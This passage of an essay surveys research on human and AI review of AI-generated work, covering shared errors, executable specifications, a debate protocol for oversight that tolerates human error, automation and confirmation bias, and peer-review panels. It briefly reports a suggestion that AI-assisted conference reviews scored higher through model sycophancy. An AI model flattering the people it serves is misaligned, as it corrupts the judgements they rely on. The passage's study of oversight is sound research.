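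These differences give each office a reason to measure how often its own reviewers and the model make the same errors. Amoei and colleagues propose that, before adopting a model, a hospital have its doctors and the model diagnose the same cases separately. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the doctor is wrong in 8 per cent, only the model in 6 per cent, and both in 1.5 per cent. The doctor's total error rate is therefore 9.5 per cent and the model's is 7.5 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7 per cent of cases (0.095 × 0.075), so they share about twice as many errors as independence would predict.

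Such an audit needs many cases, because shared errors are rare. Suppose the hospital will accept a model only if the audit can rule out a shared-error rate above 1.2 times chance. Amoei and colleagues calculate that, at these error rates, a doctor and model with independent errors would pass only 3 per cent of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60 per cent of audits with 20,000. The council could never review that many drafts. Planting errors would help, because it makes misses more common, but the 20 suggested in the last section would reveal only a very large overlap.

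### Checks that do not rely on opinion

If reviewers share an error, one option is to look for a test that doesn't depend on their judgement. Zietsman (2026) argues for this approach in computer code. When one model writes a program and another reviews it with nothing else to go on, the reviewer can only check whether the code is consistent with itself, not whether it does what the customer wanted. Zietsman's remedy is an executable specification, a list of required behaviours that a computer can test automatically, with each test giving a pass or a fail. For instance, the specification might require that when ten items are shown five to a page, the second page contains items 6 to 10.

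In three small experiments, Zietsman planted one bug in each of five short programs. The first set contained textbook bugs, and Claude found all of them every time. The second set broke the rules of a particular trade. A first attempt failed because comments in the code stated the rules, giving Claude a specification to check the code against. After Zietsman removed the comments, Claude still found three bugs in every run and a fourth in four runs out of five. It never found the fifth, a method of estimating interest rates that looks reasonable but is not the one bond traders use.

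The third experiment used four models from three families, each reviewing every program five times. One program broke a medical record-keeping rule that codes for external causes of injury may not appear as the main diagnosis. The models missed this in all 20 reviews. Another program swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Three of the models missed that every time, and Claude stated that the swapped figures were correct. Gemini caught it every time, so using different models helped with the fuel error but not the medical one.

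The specifications caught all 15 bugs, but Zietsman wrote them knowing where the bugs were and calls the results directional. Two of the four models also came from the same family. The experiments show that models from different companies can share a gap in their knowledge, but not how often this happens in ordinary code or how often a specification written in advance would cover the gap.

The council could also use a simple specification, such as a script that checks that no percentage in a draft falls below zero. That script would have stopped the 20-point fall whatever the reviewers believed about curfews. But whoever writes the specification may hold the same mistaken belief as everyone else. If the council's script measured crime by arrests, it would approve every draft that did the same. Zietsman accepts that no automatic test can catch an error in the specification itself, and recommends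 finding such errors by watching how people fare with the finished product.

### A debate that allows for human error

Fuzzy tasks have no specification that can be run as a check, so Bowkis and colleagues look to scalable oversight instead. In one form, debate, two AI systems argue about a statement and a person judges the small questions that decide the argument. This works only if the person answers them correctly, or at least errs at random, because a systematic error would let the wrong side win every time.

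In 2025 Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's four authors, outlined a protocol that tolerates some systematic error. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which. One debater, Alice, defends the statement and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob chooses a set of questions, up to a fraction ε of the total, and whenever a person answers one of them during the debate, he may replace the answer with any other. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win only if she has an argument that holds up whatever set Bob picks.

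Suppose ε is 2 per cent, and Alice claims that curfews prevent crime. If her argument rests on people's belief that police records are complete, and questions about police records make up 1 per cent of the total, Bob can overrule all of them and she loses. If she can also make the case separately from hospital admissions and from insurance claims, and blocking each would use another 1 per cent, Bob can't block all three. Alice therefore needs an argument that doesn't depend on one small area where people may all be wrong. In practice, nobody could list every question in Bob's set, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it about each question as it comes up. Random sampling would check that the copy doesn't reject too many.

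Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory and AI safety, asked how anyone could determine ε by experiment, since many of the questions people would have to answer have no known correct answer to check against. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which would provide some evidence about ε. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it slightly. This second method would choose a practical value for ε without any assurance that the value is safe.

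Comparing individuals with a better team is a sensible way to find errors that the team doesn't make. But if both share a false belief, their answers match and the measured error is zero. In 1880, for example, a team of expert physicists would have agreed with the average physicist that the aether existed. Dai's objection therefore still applies to shared errors, which are the main concern of this position.

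The value of ε also depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong on 2 per cent of the questions they normally meet but on far more of those that skilled debaters steer them towards. If all the questions that bear on a narrow subject make up less than ε of the total, Bob can overrule every one, and Alice loses even when she is right.

The protocol is so far a theoretical sketch. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, say existing forms of debate have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may all be wrong together.

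### What variety still removes

Supporters of varied panels can accept most of this argument and still want a second reviewer. Suppose a set of drafts contains 100 errors. Every reviewer misses 10 of them, and each independently misses 30 per cent of the other 90. One reviewer leaves 10 + 27 = 37 errors, two leave 18, three leave 12 and five leave 10. No panel leaves fewer than 10, but a second and third reviewer together catch two-thirds of the errors the first one missed.

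You can't tell from the correlation between reviewers whether there is such a floor. In this example the correlation is 0.19. Suppose instead that no error is certain to get through, but that each reviewer misses 16 per cent of 50 easy errors and 58 per cent of 50 hard ones. As before, one reviewer leaves 37 errors, two leave 18, and the correlation is 0.19, but now five reviewers leave only 3 and ten leave almost none. An office that knew only the correlation could not tell whether more reviewers would eventually catch everything or whether it needed an external check. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that the pattern of shared errors mattered as well as their overall correlation.

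A weak reviewer can be worth adding if its mistakes differ from those of the other reviewers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of AI forecasting, notes that a less accurate forecaster with uncorrelated errors can improve a group more than a better one who repeats what the group already knows. When Hossain and colleagues added the five small models to the six leading ones, the majority vote got six more of the 400 pairs right, and 12 more of 300 pairs about safety, although the small models were right only 66 per cent of the time on the 400 pairs. However, the three best judges did better on the 400 pairs without any help.

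With Kohli's nine models, the number of errors an office lets through depends heavily on how it handles disagreement. The models' majority vote got 280 of the 1,000 items wrong. All nine gave the same answer on only 319 items, and they were right on 290 of those. If an office looked up the correct answer to each of the other 681, it would let through 29 errors, about a tenth as many as with the majority vote. That would take a lot of work, and it is possible only for items whose answers can be looked up. The office also couldn't tell the remaining 29 errors from the 290 correct answers by the votes, since all nine models agreed on both.

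## Experiments on whether reviewers pass errors that match their beliefs

Much of the evidence that reviewers are more lenient toward errors that match their beliefs predates AI, including Mahoney's study of journal referees. Researchers have since run experiments in which people check what they believe is a machine's work. Many of these test whether people trust the machine too much, like the policy officer, rather than whether they favour output that suits their views, like the councillor. A colleague with opposite views would help catch the errors the councillor misses, but perhaps not those the policy officer misses.

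### Advice that fits a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, looked for both problems in three Dutch experiments. Participants played school board members who had to let one of three teachers go after a trial year. For each teacher, they saw a short written assessment from the personnel office and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her performance. Half the participants read that an algorithm had produced the score, and the other half read that consultants had. Everyone read that the score was 95 per cent accurate.

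The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so anyone who dismissed her was following the score against the other evidence. In the first experiment, with 605 members of the public, 11.5 per cent dismissed her when the score came from the algorithm and 11.9 per cent when it came from consultants, so people deferred no more to the algorithm than to the consultants. About four in five instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written assessment.

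The second experiment, with 904 people, added a test of selective adherence. The teacher with the lowest score had a Dutch surname for some participants and was called El Amrani for others. El Amrani is a name common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, a group often stereotyped negatively in the Netherlands. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that the 792 participants of Dutch descent followed the low score 12.3 per cent of the time when it belonged to El Amrani and 8.6 per cent of the time when it belonged to a teacher with a Dutch surname.

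That is about 47 people out of 383 compared with 35 out of 409. The difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold only if the test counts differences in the predicted direction alone (p = 0.042). If the test counts both directions, p is 0.083. The experiment would have needed more than 1,000 people for each name to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size in a two-sided test.

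The third experiment repeated the second with 1,345 civil servants, 1,203 of them of Dutch descent, and the result reversed. They followed the low score 5.0 per cent of the time for El Amrani and 8.3 per cent for the teacher with a Dutch name. The figures for each source of advice were:

| Who decided, and whose score they saw | Teacher with a Dutch name | Teacher named El Amrani |
|---|---|---|
| Public, algorithm's score | 10.6% | 11.6% |
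| Public, consultants' score | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm's score | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants' score | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Among the public, nearly all of the difference came from people who thought consultants had produced the score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that people followed both kinds of advice selectively, because the difference in effect between the two sources was small enough to be chance (p = 0.147). That is a fair reading of the statistics, but it doesn't show that the effect was equally large for both. For the algorithm's score alone, the comparison is 22 people out of 189 with 23 out of 216, which is hardly any evidence that people followed it selectively.

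Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the reversal to a scandal. The Dutch tax authority had used an algorithm that included nationality among its criteria to select childcare benefit claims for closer checks. Officials then examined those claims by hand and wrongly accused many families, most of them with dual nationality, of fraud. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the civil servants took the survey in February. A third of them mentioned the case when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. On this account, the scandal had made them alert to discrimination, and they tried especially hard to avoid it.

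The survey partly supports this explanation. The civil servants followed the algorithm's score less often than the consultants' (4.8 against 8.6 per cent), but the gap was smaller, and no longer statistically significant, among the 498 who had not known that public bodies use algorithms. The scandal may well have made people distrust algorithms. It is less clear whether it also changed how they treated El Amrani, because the comparison between those who knew and those who didn't covers only the source of the score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider two other explanations. The civil servants may have wanted to appear unprejudiced, especially on a panel with links to the government, or their training may have made them fairer than the public. The third experiment changed both the participants and the timing, so its results can't separate these explanations.

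The scandal is also a real case in which reviewers failed to correct a biased system. The officials who examined the claims were supposed to be the human check, but the Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory.

Studies of American bail decisions, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc summarise, found similar patterns. In Kentucky, judges were more likely to override a low risk score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white one. Laypeople whom Green and Chen asked to predict reoffending followed the algorithm more closely when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white one as low risk.

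These findings concern whom people apply advice to, and none shows people missing an error. The score of 4 might have been right, and a participant who believed it was 95 per cent accurate had good reason to follow it. The Dutch experiments also did not measure what each participant thought of Moroccan-Dutch teachers. If only a third of participants held the stereotype, the effect among them would be much larger than the average effect.

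### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

The two experiments by Recchia and colleagues do use answers known to be right or wrong. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question, discussed it freely with GPT-3.5, and then answered again. When asked directly beforehand, GPT-3.5 had answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

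People got 55 per cent right on their own and 71 per cent after talking to the model, which is less than the 75 per cent they would have scored by copying it. We can use the full results, in the extended version by Recchia and colleagues, to estimate how often people ended up wrong when the model was wrong and when it was right. Each person faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 people ended up right on it, a miss rate of about 63 per cent. Since people averaged 71 per cent overall, they must also have ended up wrong on about 100 of the 576 questions that the model had got right. Together, these results give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6, far below the 2.12 of the imaginary reviewers at the start.

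Even the 72 successes overstate how well the reviewers did. In 20, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people caught the model in a contradiction or pieced the answer together from several replies. The rest were mostly luck or slips.

Half the participants had first read two short arguments written by the model, one for each answer. They scored 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the others. That difference could be chance, but an unplanned analysis by Recchia and colleagues found a clear gain on the quarter of questions where the model was wrong. If the arguments made no difference on the other questions, the overall gap of 4 points would mean a gain of about 16 points on these. The arguments also made people more cautious about the model's answers. Talking to the model multiplied the odds that participants gave its answer by about three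 if they had read the arguments and by about five if they had not.

Kenton and colleagues, who used weak models as judges in a 2024 study, also found that hearing both sides helped when the model under review was wrong. But their judges were less accurate when the model was right, while Recchia's participants were not. Asking a tool for the best case against its own draft costs the council almost nothing, so it is worth planning a test of this result.

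The main experiment gave people more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions of the same four kinds over several weeks. For each question, people stated their confidence, read an answer from GPT-4 and stated their confidence again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and stated their confidence a third time. They knew the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

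Half of them also received a list of questions, written by the model, to guide their research. The lists didn't help. People who received one scored 73 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the others. Specialists who looked at the lists for the 12 wrong answers thought only 39 per cent of the questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

This research made people more confident even in the model's wrong answers, though the increase was smaller than for right ones. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. One wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

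That can be a sensible conclusion in a single case. Suppose 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for 40 per cent of wrong answers and an apparent one for 10 per cent of right answers. Someone who finds no contradiction should multiply the odds that the answer is right by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If the odds were 3 to 1 before, they become 4.5 to 1, and her confidence rises from 75 to 82 per cent, though she will sometimes be wrong through no fault of her own.

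But this excuse doesn't work for the average. Someone who does find a contradiction should multiply the odds by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Among ten wrong answers, six get multiplied by 1.5 and four by 0.25, and the typical (geometric mean) change is

(1.5⁶ × 0.25⁴)^(1/10) ≈ 0.73.

So her odds on wrong answers should on average fall by about a quarter. Whatever the two percentages are, if she has judged them correctly and weighs the evidence properly, it can't on average make her surer of a wrong answer by this measure. Recchia and colleagues used the same measure, averaging the logarithms of the odds, and the average rose. Either the participants gave too much weight to what they found, or the web misled them about these particular questions, which is possible because the model had learned from similar text.

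Recchia and colleagues favour the first explanation, suggesting that people became surer of the whole answer whenever they confirmed any claim in it. They call this confirmation bias. People were confirming a belief that the model is usually right, and the model had given them the answer minutes earlier. Nobody had a stake in Lojban grammar, whereas the councillor favoured curfews before she opened the draft. No one received the same wrong answers from a human expert, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect depends on the source being a machine.

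An extra group of ten people answered the questions using web search alone and also averaged 73 per cent. Their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 among those who saw the model's answers. Two of the ten scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 people who had the model's help, and two others scored 50 and 58. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the wider spread would make sense if reading the model's answer pulls both good and bad researchers towards the model's accuracy.

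Both models date from 2023, and newer ones would answer more of these questions correctly. Reviewers would then see fewer errors, but they would also have more reason to assume that any given answer is right, and their habit of treating an unsuccessful search as confirmation would be harder to break.

### The same wrong grade from a colleague or a machine

In a more recent experiment, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong grade. The grade was too harsh for some teachers and too lenient for others. The researchers attributed the same wrong grades to a person for some teachers and to an AI system for others. According to Silicon Canals, the participants were 1,339 working teachers in Greece. In the example it describes, four of five parts of the answer were correct and the work deserved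 an 8, but the grade shown was a 5.

Teachers corrected lenient grades about equally often whether the grades were attributed to AI or to a colleague, but they were less likely to correct a harsh grade if it carried the AI label. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that the label widened the "grading fairness gap" by 22 per cent. This gap measures how far off the teacher's revised mark was. For example, if teachers on average left a colleague's harsh grade one mark too low, they would leave the AI's about 1.2 marks too low. The 22 per cent is not the share of errors that teachers missed or the increase in missed errors.

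Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. Megalokonomou told the school that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence", but they don't give it the same credit for being lenient.

If she is right, this is more complicated than ordinary automation bias, which would have made teachers less likely to correct the lenient grades too. Teachers may expect a machine to be strict and so find a strict grade from one unsurprising. The harsh grade would then match their beliefs about machines, but the experiment varied only the label and the direction of the error, not teachers' beliefs about the student or about grading. A further experiment could easily test whether teachers known for tough marking let more harsh errors through, and whether the AI label matters less to them.

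The effect of a label also seems to depend on the task. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*, describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages shifted their views by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert, and most readers believed the label. The experiment didn't test whether people spot mistakes, only whether they are persuaded, but it gives little support to the hope that readers will examine a political text more strictly when they know an AI wrote it.

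### Reviewers who like AI

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether people's trust in AI affects which errors they catch. They asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, which let them decide where the errors went. Each person checked ten tables, and the last seven counted towards the results. Four of those seven contained an error.

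At least a week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI. Those who viewed it favourably later left more of its errors uncorrected. Sceptics flagged more errors and wrongly flagged more correct figures, but were more accurate overall. The pattern remained after Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. However, they did not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may be better checkers for some other reason.

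The sceptics' advantage may also depend on how many errors there are. With four suggestions in seven wrong, someone who flagged everything would score 57 per cent and someone who accepted everything 43 per cent, so flagging readily helps. A hypothetical sceptic who misses 30 per cent of errors and flags 25 per cent of correct figures is almost exactly as good at telling right from wrong as an enthusiast who misses 45 per cent and flags 15 per cent (d′ is about 1.2 for both). On the seven tables, the sceptic would score 72 per cent and the enthusiast 68. If only one figure in 20 were wrong, the sceptic would score 75 per cent and the enthusiast 84. A council that worries more about missed errors than wasted checks might still prefer the sceptic.

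Beck and colleagues also varied three features of the task at random:

- Some people could earn a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate 10 per cent. It made no meaningful difference.
- Some saw three correct suggestions at the start and others saw three wrong ones. Neither group reviewed the later tables differently.
- Some had to type in the right figure whenever they flagged a wrong one. They flagged less, which meant more missed errors but also fewer false alarms.

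The bonus was small and most people had no realistic chance of winning it, so we can learn little from it about the effect of larger payments. But Recchia and colleagues offered some of their freelancers $15 for each correct answer, and those people also became more confident in wrong answers after doing research. If reviewers in these experiments were already trying, paying them to try harder couldn't help much. The effect of the extra typing is more useful in practice, because it implies that an office that makes reviewers justify every rejection but lets them approve with one click should expect more approvals.

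How often people caught errors depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82 per cent of misspelt figures and about 77 per cent of figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors they could recognise only by applying the rules for what counts as an emission. The rules were at the bottom of every screen, but evidently many people did not understand them well enough to use them, which looks more like a blind spot than misplaced trust.

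None of the participants had an obvious reason to want a company's emissions to look high or low. Liking AI is a belief about the source of the figures, so it should make a person more lenient towards the AI's errors in both directions. To test whether reviewers pass errors that match their beliefs, the researchers could have asked climate campaigners and oil company staff to check the same tables, with some figures too high and others too low.

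### Doctors who already have a diagnosis

Medicine suits such a test because doctors often form a view before seeing the AI's. Rosbach and colleagues reported in 2024 that introducing AI into computational pathology led to confirmation bias, as Recchia and colleagues note in their survey of earlier work.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how professional radiologists combine their own information with an AI's predictions. Background information about the patient improved the radiologists' performance on average, but the AI's predictions didn't. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists giving the predictions too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias, and wrongly treating them as independent of what they already knew.

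That second mistake could make an AI error especially convincing when it fits a radiologist's first impression. A radiologist might be 80 per cent sure of pneumonia, or 4 to 1, because of a shadow on the X-ray, and the AI might also predict pneumonia. If its prediction were independent and four times as likely for a patient who has pneumonia as for one who doesn't, the odds would rise to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. But if the AI is reacting to the same shadow, its agreement adds almost no information and she should stay near 80 per cent. If she treated it as an independent second opinion, she would be about 14 percentage points too confident. Her tendency to underweight AI would offset some of this. The experiment did not plant errors to match each radiologist's first impression, so it can't show which mistake has the larger effect.

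In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) asked 372 Danish general practitioners to diagnose and treat imaginary patients who might have a urinary tract infection, once before and once after receiving a test result. To vary the label but not the accuracy, they told some doctors that the result was an AI's prediction and others that it came from a dipstick, the usual quick test. Because each doctor commits to a view first, the same procedure could be used to test whether doctors accept wrong results more often when those results agree with them.

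### An experiment that would settle the question

To find out whether reviewers pass errors because the errors match their beliefs, researchers need to show the same planted errors to people with opposing beliefs. For example, they could recruit supporters and opponents of curfews, record their views some weeks in advance, and ask them to check an AI-written summary on the topic, presenting the task as an ordinary editing job.

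Each error would come in two mirrored versions. One is the curfew draft's false claim of a 20-percentage-point fall. In the other, arrests go from 5 per cent to 6 per cent, and the summary wrongly calls this a rise of 20 percentage points. Each reviewer would see one version of each error, chosen at random.

Using reviewers from only one side would give misleading results, because mirrored errors are rarely equally hard. A rate of 5 per cent can't fall by 20 points, but it could rise by 20, so the first version is easier to catch. Imagine these miss rates:

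| Reviewers | False fall | False rise |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of curfews | 40% | 50% |
| Opponents of curfews | 20% | 70% |

Judged alone, the supporters seem to be stricter with claims that help their side. Comparing them with the opponents corrects this. The effect of an error being congenial is

½[(40 − 50) + (70 − 20)] = 20 percentage points,

where each bracket subtracts a group's miss rate for the unwelcome version from its rate for the welcome one. The difference in difficulty cancels out, because the false fall is welcome to one group and unwelcome to the other. So does a difference in skill, if one side happens to contain better statisticians, as long as skill helps equally with both versions.

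A third group with no view on curfews would show whether supporters are unusually relaxed or opponents unusually suspicious. If this group missed 40 per cent of the falsely reported falls, supporters would be behaving normally and opponents would be unusually suspicious. If it missed 20 per cent, supporters would be unusually relaxed. Mahoney's study of referees gives weak evidence for suspicion. The summary should also include accurate statements that please each side, to test whether reviewers delete the ones they dislike.

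Labelling half the summaries as a colleague's work would separate reviewers' trust in AI from their agreement with the content. If the AI label raised miss rates equally for errors that matched reviewers' beliefs and errors that didn't, that would be automation bias. If it raised them only for matching errors, the two biases would be reinforcing each other. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expected something similar because they thought an algorithm's apparent neutrality could make people feel free to act on their prejudices, but they found no sign of this in their second experiment.

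Researchers would need nearly 400 judgements of each kind of error to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a miss rate of 50 per cent from one of 60 per cent. They would need more if each person contributed several, because one reader's carelessness would affect all of that reader's judgements. Errors should also be rare enough that people behave as they would at work, so researchers would have to use long documents and pay people to read them.

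Finally, the experiment could require half the reviewers to open the source for every figure before approving it. If their miss rates no longer depended on which side an error helped, the council could manage with one reviewer who followed this routine strictly. If the rates still differed even with the correct figure on the screen, someone who disagreed with the councillor would also have to read the draft.

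## Evidence on whether more reviewers, or more varied ones, catch more

If someone who disagrees with the councillor also reads her draft, the council gains both a second reviewer and a different outlook. To find out which catches errors, researchers would have to compare one reviewer with two similar ones, and two similar reviewers with two different ones. Most studies make only one of these comparisons, often on tasks other than checking AI output.

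### What an extra reviewer adds

In 2025 a nonsensical AI-generated paper ranked in the top 17 per cent of submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. *Writing That is Language Now?* (2025) reports that two reviewers gave it 8 out of 10, while a third recognised it as AI-generated and wrote that it "appears technically sophisticated but lacks genuine substance". The organisers later rejected it.

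The paper would probably have passed review with only the first two reviewers, so adding a third helped. Nothing in the account suggests that the third reviewer had a different background from the others, so the case is not evidence that variety helps. The third reviewer made a difference only because the organisers acted on a single objection, since the scores alone would have left the paper near the top.

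Such cases usually become known only when somebody catches the paper, which makes review look better than it is. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, scanned 300 ICLR submissions and listed 50 with at least one invented reference. Some of these had average ratings of 8 out of 10. The company's head told Fortune (2026) that peer reviewers had already missed the references. His company benefits if the problem looks serious, but anyone can check whether a reference exists. Reviewers do sometimes catch invented references. The Decoder describes another ICLR submission whose authors withdrew it after reviewers found invented titles and a co-author named "Jane Doe".

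Adding reviewers helps less if they have a model write their reviews. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran his company's detector on the conference's reviews and classified 15,899 of them as entirely AI-generated. If each paper gets four reviews and each review has a 21 per cent chance of being entirely AI-generated, about one paper in five gets at least two such reviews. Those reviews may come from the same model, which would give the paper fewer independent reviewers than it seems to have.

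Emi also found that reviews with more AI involvement had higher scores, which he thinks may be due to sycophancy. Reviewers who use AI may instead be more generous, or may have been assigned better papers. Submissions containing more AI text received lower scores, so reviewers as a whole did not favour AI-written papers.

ICLR (2026) ran two detectors on all the reviews and told the area chairs, who oversee reviews for a group of papers, which reviews both detectors classed as entirely AI-generated. ICLR used detectors on papers only to decide which suspicious ones area chairs should examine, and required concrete evidence, such as an invented reference, before rejecting any.

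Researchers can measure how many errors reviewers miss by planting known errors in a manuscript. Schroter and colleagues sent papers with nine major planted errors to 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ (*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, 2008). On the first paper, the average reviewer found 2.58 of the nine. Training made little difference. In an earlier trial, reviewers for the same journal commented on about two of eight planted weaknesses (Godlee, Gale and Martyn, 1998).

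These reviewers worked alone, but we can use their miss rate to roughly estimate how many errors a panel would find. A reviewer who finds 2.58 of nine errors misses about 71 per cent. If all nine errors were equally hard to find and reviewers missed them independently, three reviewers would together find 5.7 and five would find 7.3. But some errors were much easier to find than others. Of the reviewers who recommended rejecting the papers, more than 60 per cent noticed that the researchers had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way.

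Suppose each reviewer has a 60 per cent chance of finding each of three errors and a 13 per cent chance of finding each of the other six. The average reviewer still finds 2.58 errors, but three reviewers now find 4.9 between them and five find 6.0. A third reviewer is still well worth having when each reviewer misses this many. Even five would miss about a third of the errors, nearly all of them among the six that are harder to find.

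### When number multiplies skill

Adding people to a panel does little if none of them can do the task. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to judge whether English articles were written by a person or a model. Half were written by models. Four of the first five freelancers hired either never used language models or did not use them for writing. On average, these four recognised 57 per cent of the AI articles and mistook about 52 per cent of the human ones for AI, which is close to guessing.

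Suppose the council asked five such people and took a majority vote. If their mistakes were independent, the vote would recognise about 62 per cent of the AI articles and wrongly label 53 per cent of the human ones as AI. This is little better than guessing, because each person's own judgement is little better than a guess.

The fifth freelancer edited AI-generated text every day and was almost always right, so Russell and colleagues recruited four more people with similar experience. The five judged 300 articles. Individually, they were right between 79 and 96 per cent of the time, but their majority vote was wrong about only one article. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote at those accuracies would be wrong about roughly 1.5 articles, which is close to the actual result. But one mistake is too few to show that their errors were independent.

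The vote was most useful when one member had a weakness the others did not share. One of the five recognised only 5 of 30 articles written by OpenAI's o1-pro, released during the study, and none of the 30 it had written to evade detection. According to Russell and colleagues, this person relied too much on signs of informality. The majority still recognised 59 of those 60 articles. Another member, who focused on words that AI overuses and had never used Anthropic's Claude, wrongly attributed 30 per cent of human articles to AI in the round that used Claude. The majority made no mistakes in that round.

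These five people had the same expertise but looked for different clues, so a group can be alike in background and still make different mistakes. Russell and colleagues did not compare them with a more varied panel of equal skill, and tested only whether people could tell if a person or an AI wrote a text. Knowing that models overuse the word "crucial" does not help a reviewer notice an impossible figure, such as a fall of 20 percentage points from 5 per cent.

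How reviewers' votes are combined matters as well as the number of reviewers. If the researchers had attributed an article to AI whenever any of the five reviewers did, they would have mislabelled about a quarter of the human-written articles, assuming the reviewers made mistakes independently. Requiring a majority mislabelled none. This is an advantage when a flag amounts to an accusation, but not when someone can simply look up the flagged figure.

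*Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman, 2024) compared two ways of combining three people's work. Working without any AI output, 24 students marked small solar panels in aerial photographs of Israel's Negev desert. In half the teams, each member marked the photographs alone, and a panel counted if at least two of the three had marked it. In the other teams, one person marked the photographs, a second corrected the result, and a third corrected it again.

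The share of marks that were real panels was about 3 percentage points higher for the independent teams than for the teams that worked in sequence. This difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and comes from a table of 30 such tests. Both types of team found about the same share of the panels present. They made fewer false detections than individuals but did not find significantly more panels.

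That last result is surprising if people miss different panels. If each person finds 80 per cent of the panels and their misses are independent, at least two out of three people will find a given panel about 90 per cent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). One explanation for the lack of improvement is that people missed the same panels, such as those in shadow or close in colour to the ground. But the experiment had only four teams for each method, so it could easily have failed to detect a real improvement.

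Giving the more experienced members two votes did not help the teams detect panels. It would be worth checking whether senior people are better at finding errors before using seniority to settle disagreements about a draft.

### How reviewers influence one another

In the teams that worked in sequence, the second and third members could see what earlier members had marked. People who see others' judgements tend to move towards them, even when those judgements carry no information. In *Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) asked 277 medical school faculty members to score research proposals, then showed them invented scores presented as those of other reviewers. Many changed their own scores in response. Those who had given very low scores seldom raised them, so showing reviewers each other's scores may make a panel harsher as well as more uniform.

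*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz et al., 2011) found a similar problem with factual questions. In the study, 144 students estimated quantities such as crime figures, and some saw other people's estimates before revising their own. Those students' estimates became more alike without becoming more accurate as a group. A manager who saw the estimates converge might take that as confirmation that they were right.

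Seeing the councillor's approval could influence a policy officer in the same way, which is a reason for the two to mark up the draft separately before they discuss it.

Reviewers can also pay less attention when they know someone else is checking. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 people to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. Towards the end, the robot missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while people working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups spent about the same time on the pictures and examined about the same area, so the people working with the robot seem to have looked without concentrating.

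This is close to reviewing AI output that another tool has already checked. It corresponds to a rise in the human miss rate from about 16 to 34 per cent. Suppose the first check misses 20 per cent of errors. If the second reviewer's misses are independent of the first check's, an attentive reviewer would reduce that to about 3 per cent, and a less attentive one to about 7 per cent. The second reviewer is still worth having, but about twice as many errors would get through as if the first check had not made that person less attentive.

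Hiding the first reviewer's marks should help here too. The council could also plant an occasional error in routine drafts so that nobody can rely entirely on a colleague, but someone has to make sure the error never gets published.

### What different viewpoints add

Software engineers have tried to vary reviews by giving reviewers different tasks. *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (Basili and colleagues, 1996) describes a study in which professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center looked for defects in requirements documents, which state what a program should do. The developers first used their usual method, then read other documents from an assigned point of view, such as that of a tester, a designer or a user. A tester, for instance, would try to write test cases from the document and notice where it was too vague to test.

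Wherever the difference was statistically significant, the assigned viewpoints did better than the usual method. They helped more on generic documents than on the kind of NASA documents the developers already knew. Basili and colleagues estimated how well teams would do by combining the defects individuals had found, so the results leave out any gain or loss from meeting as a team.

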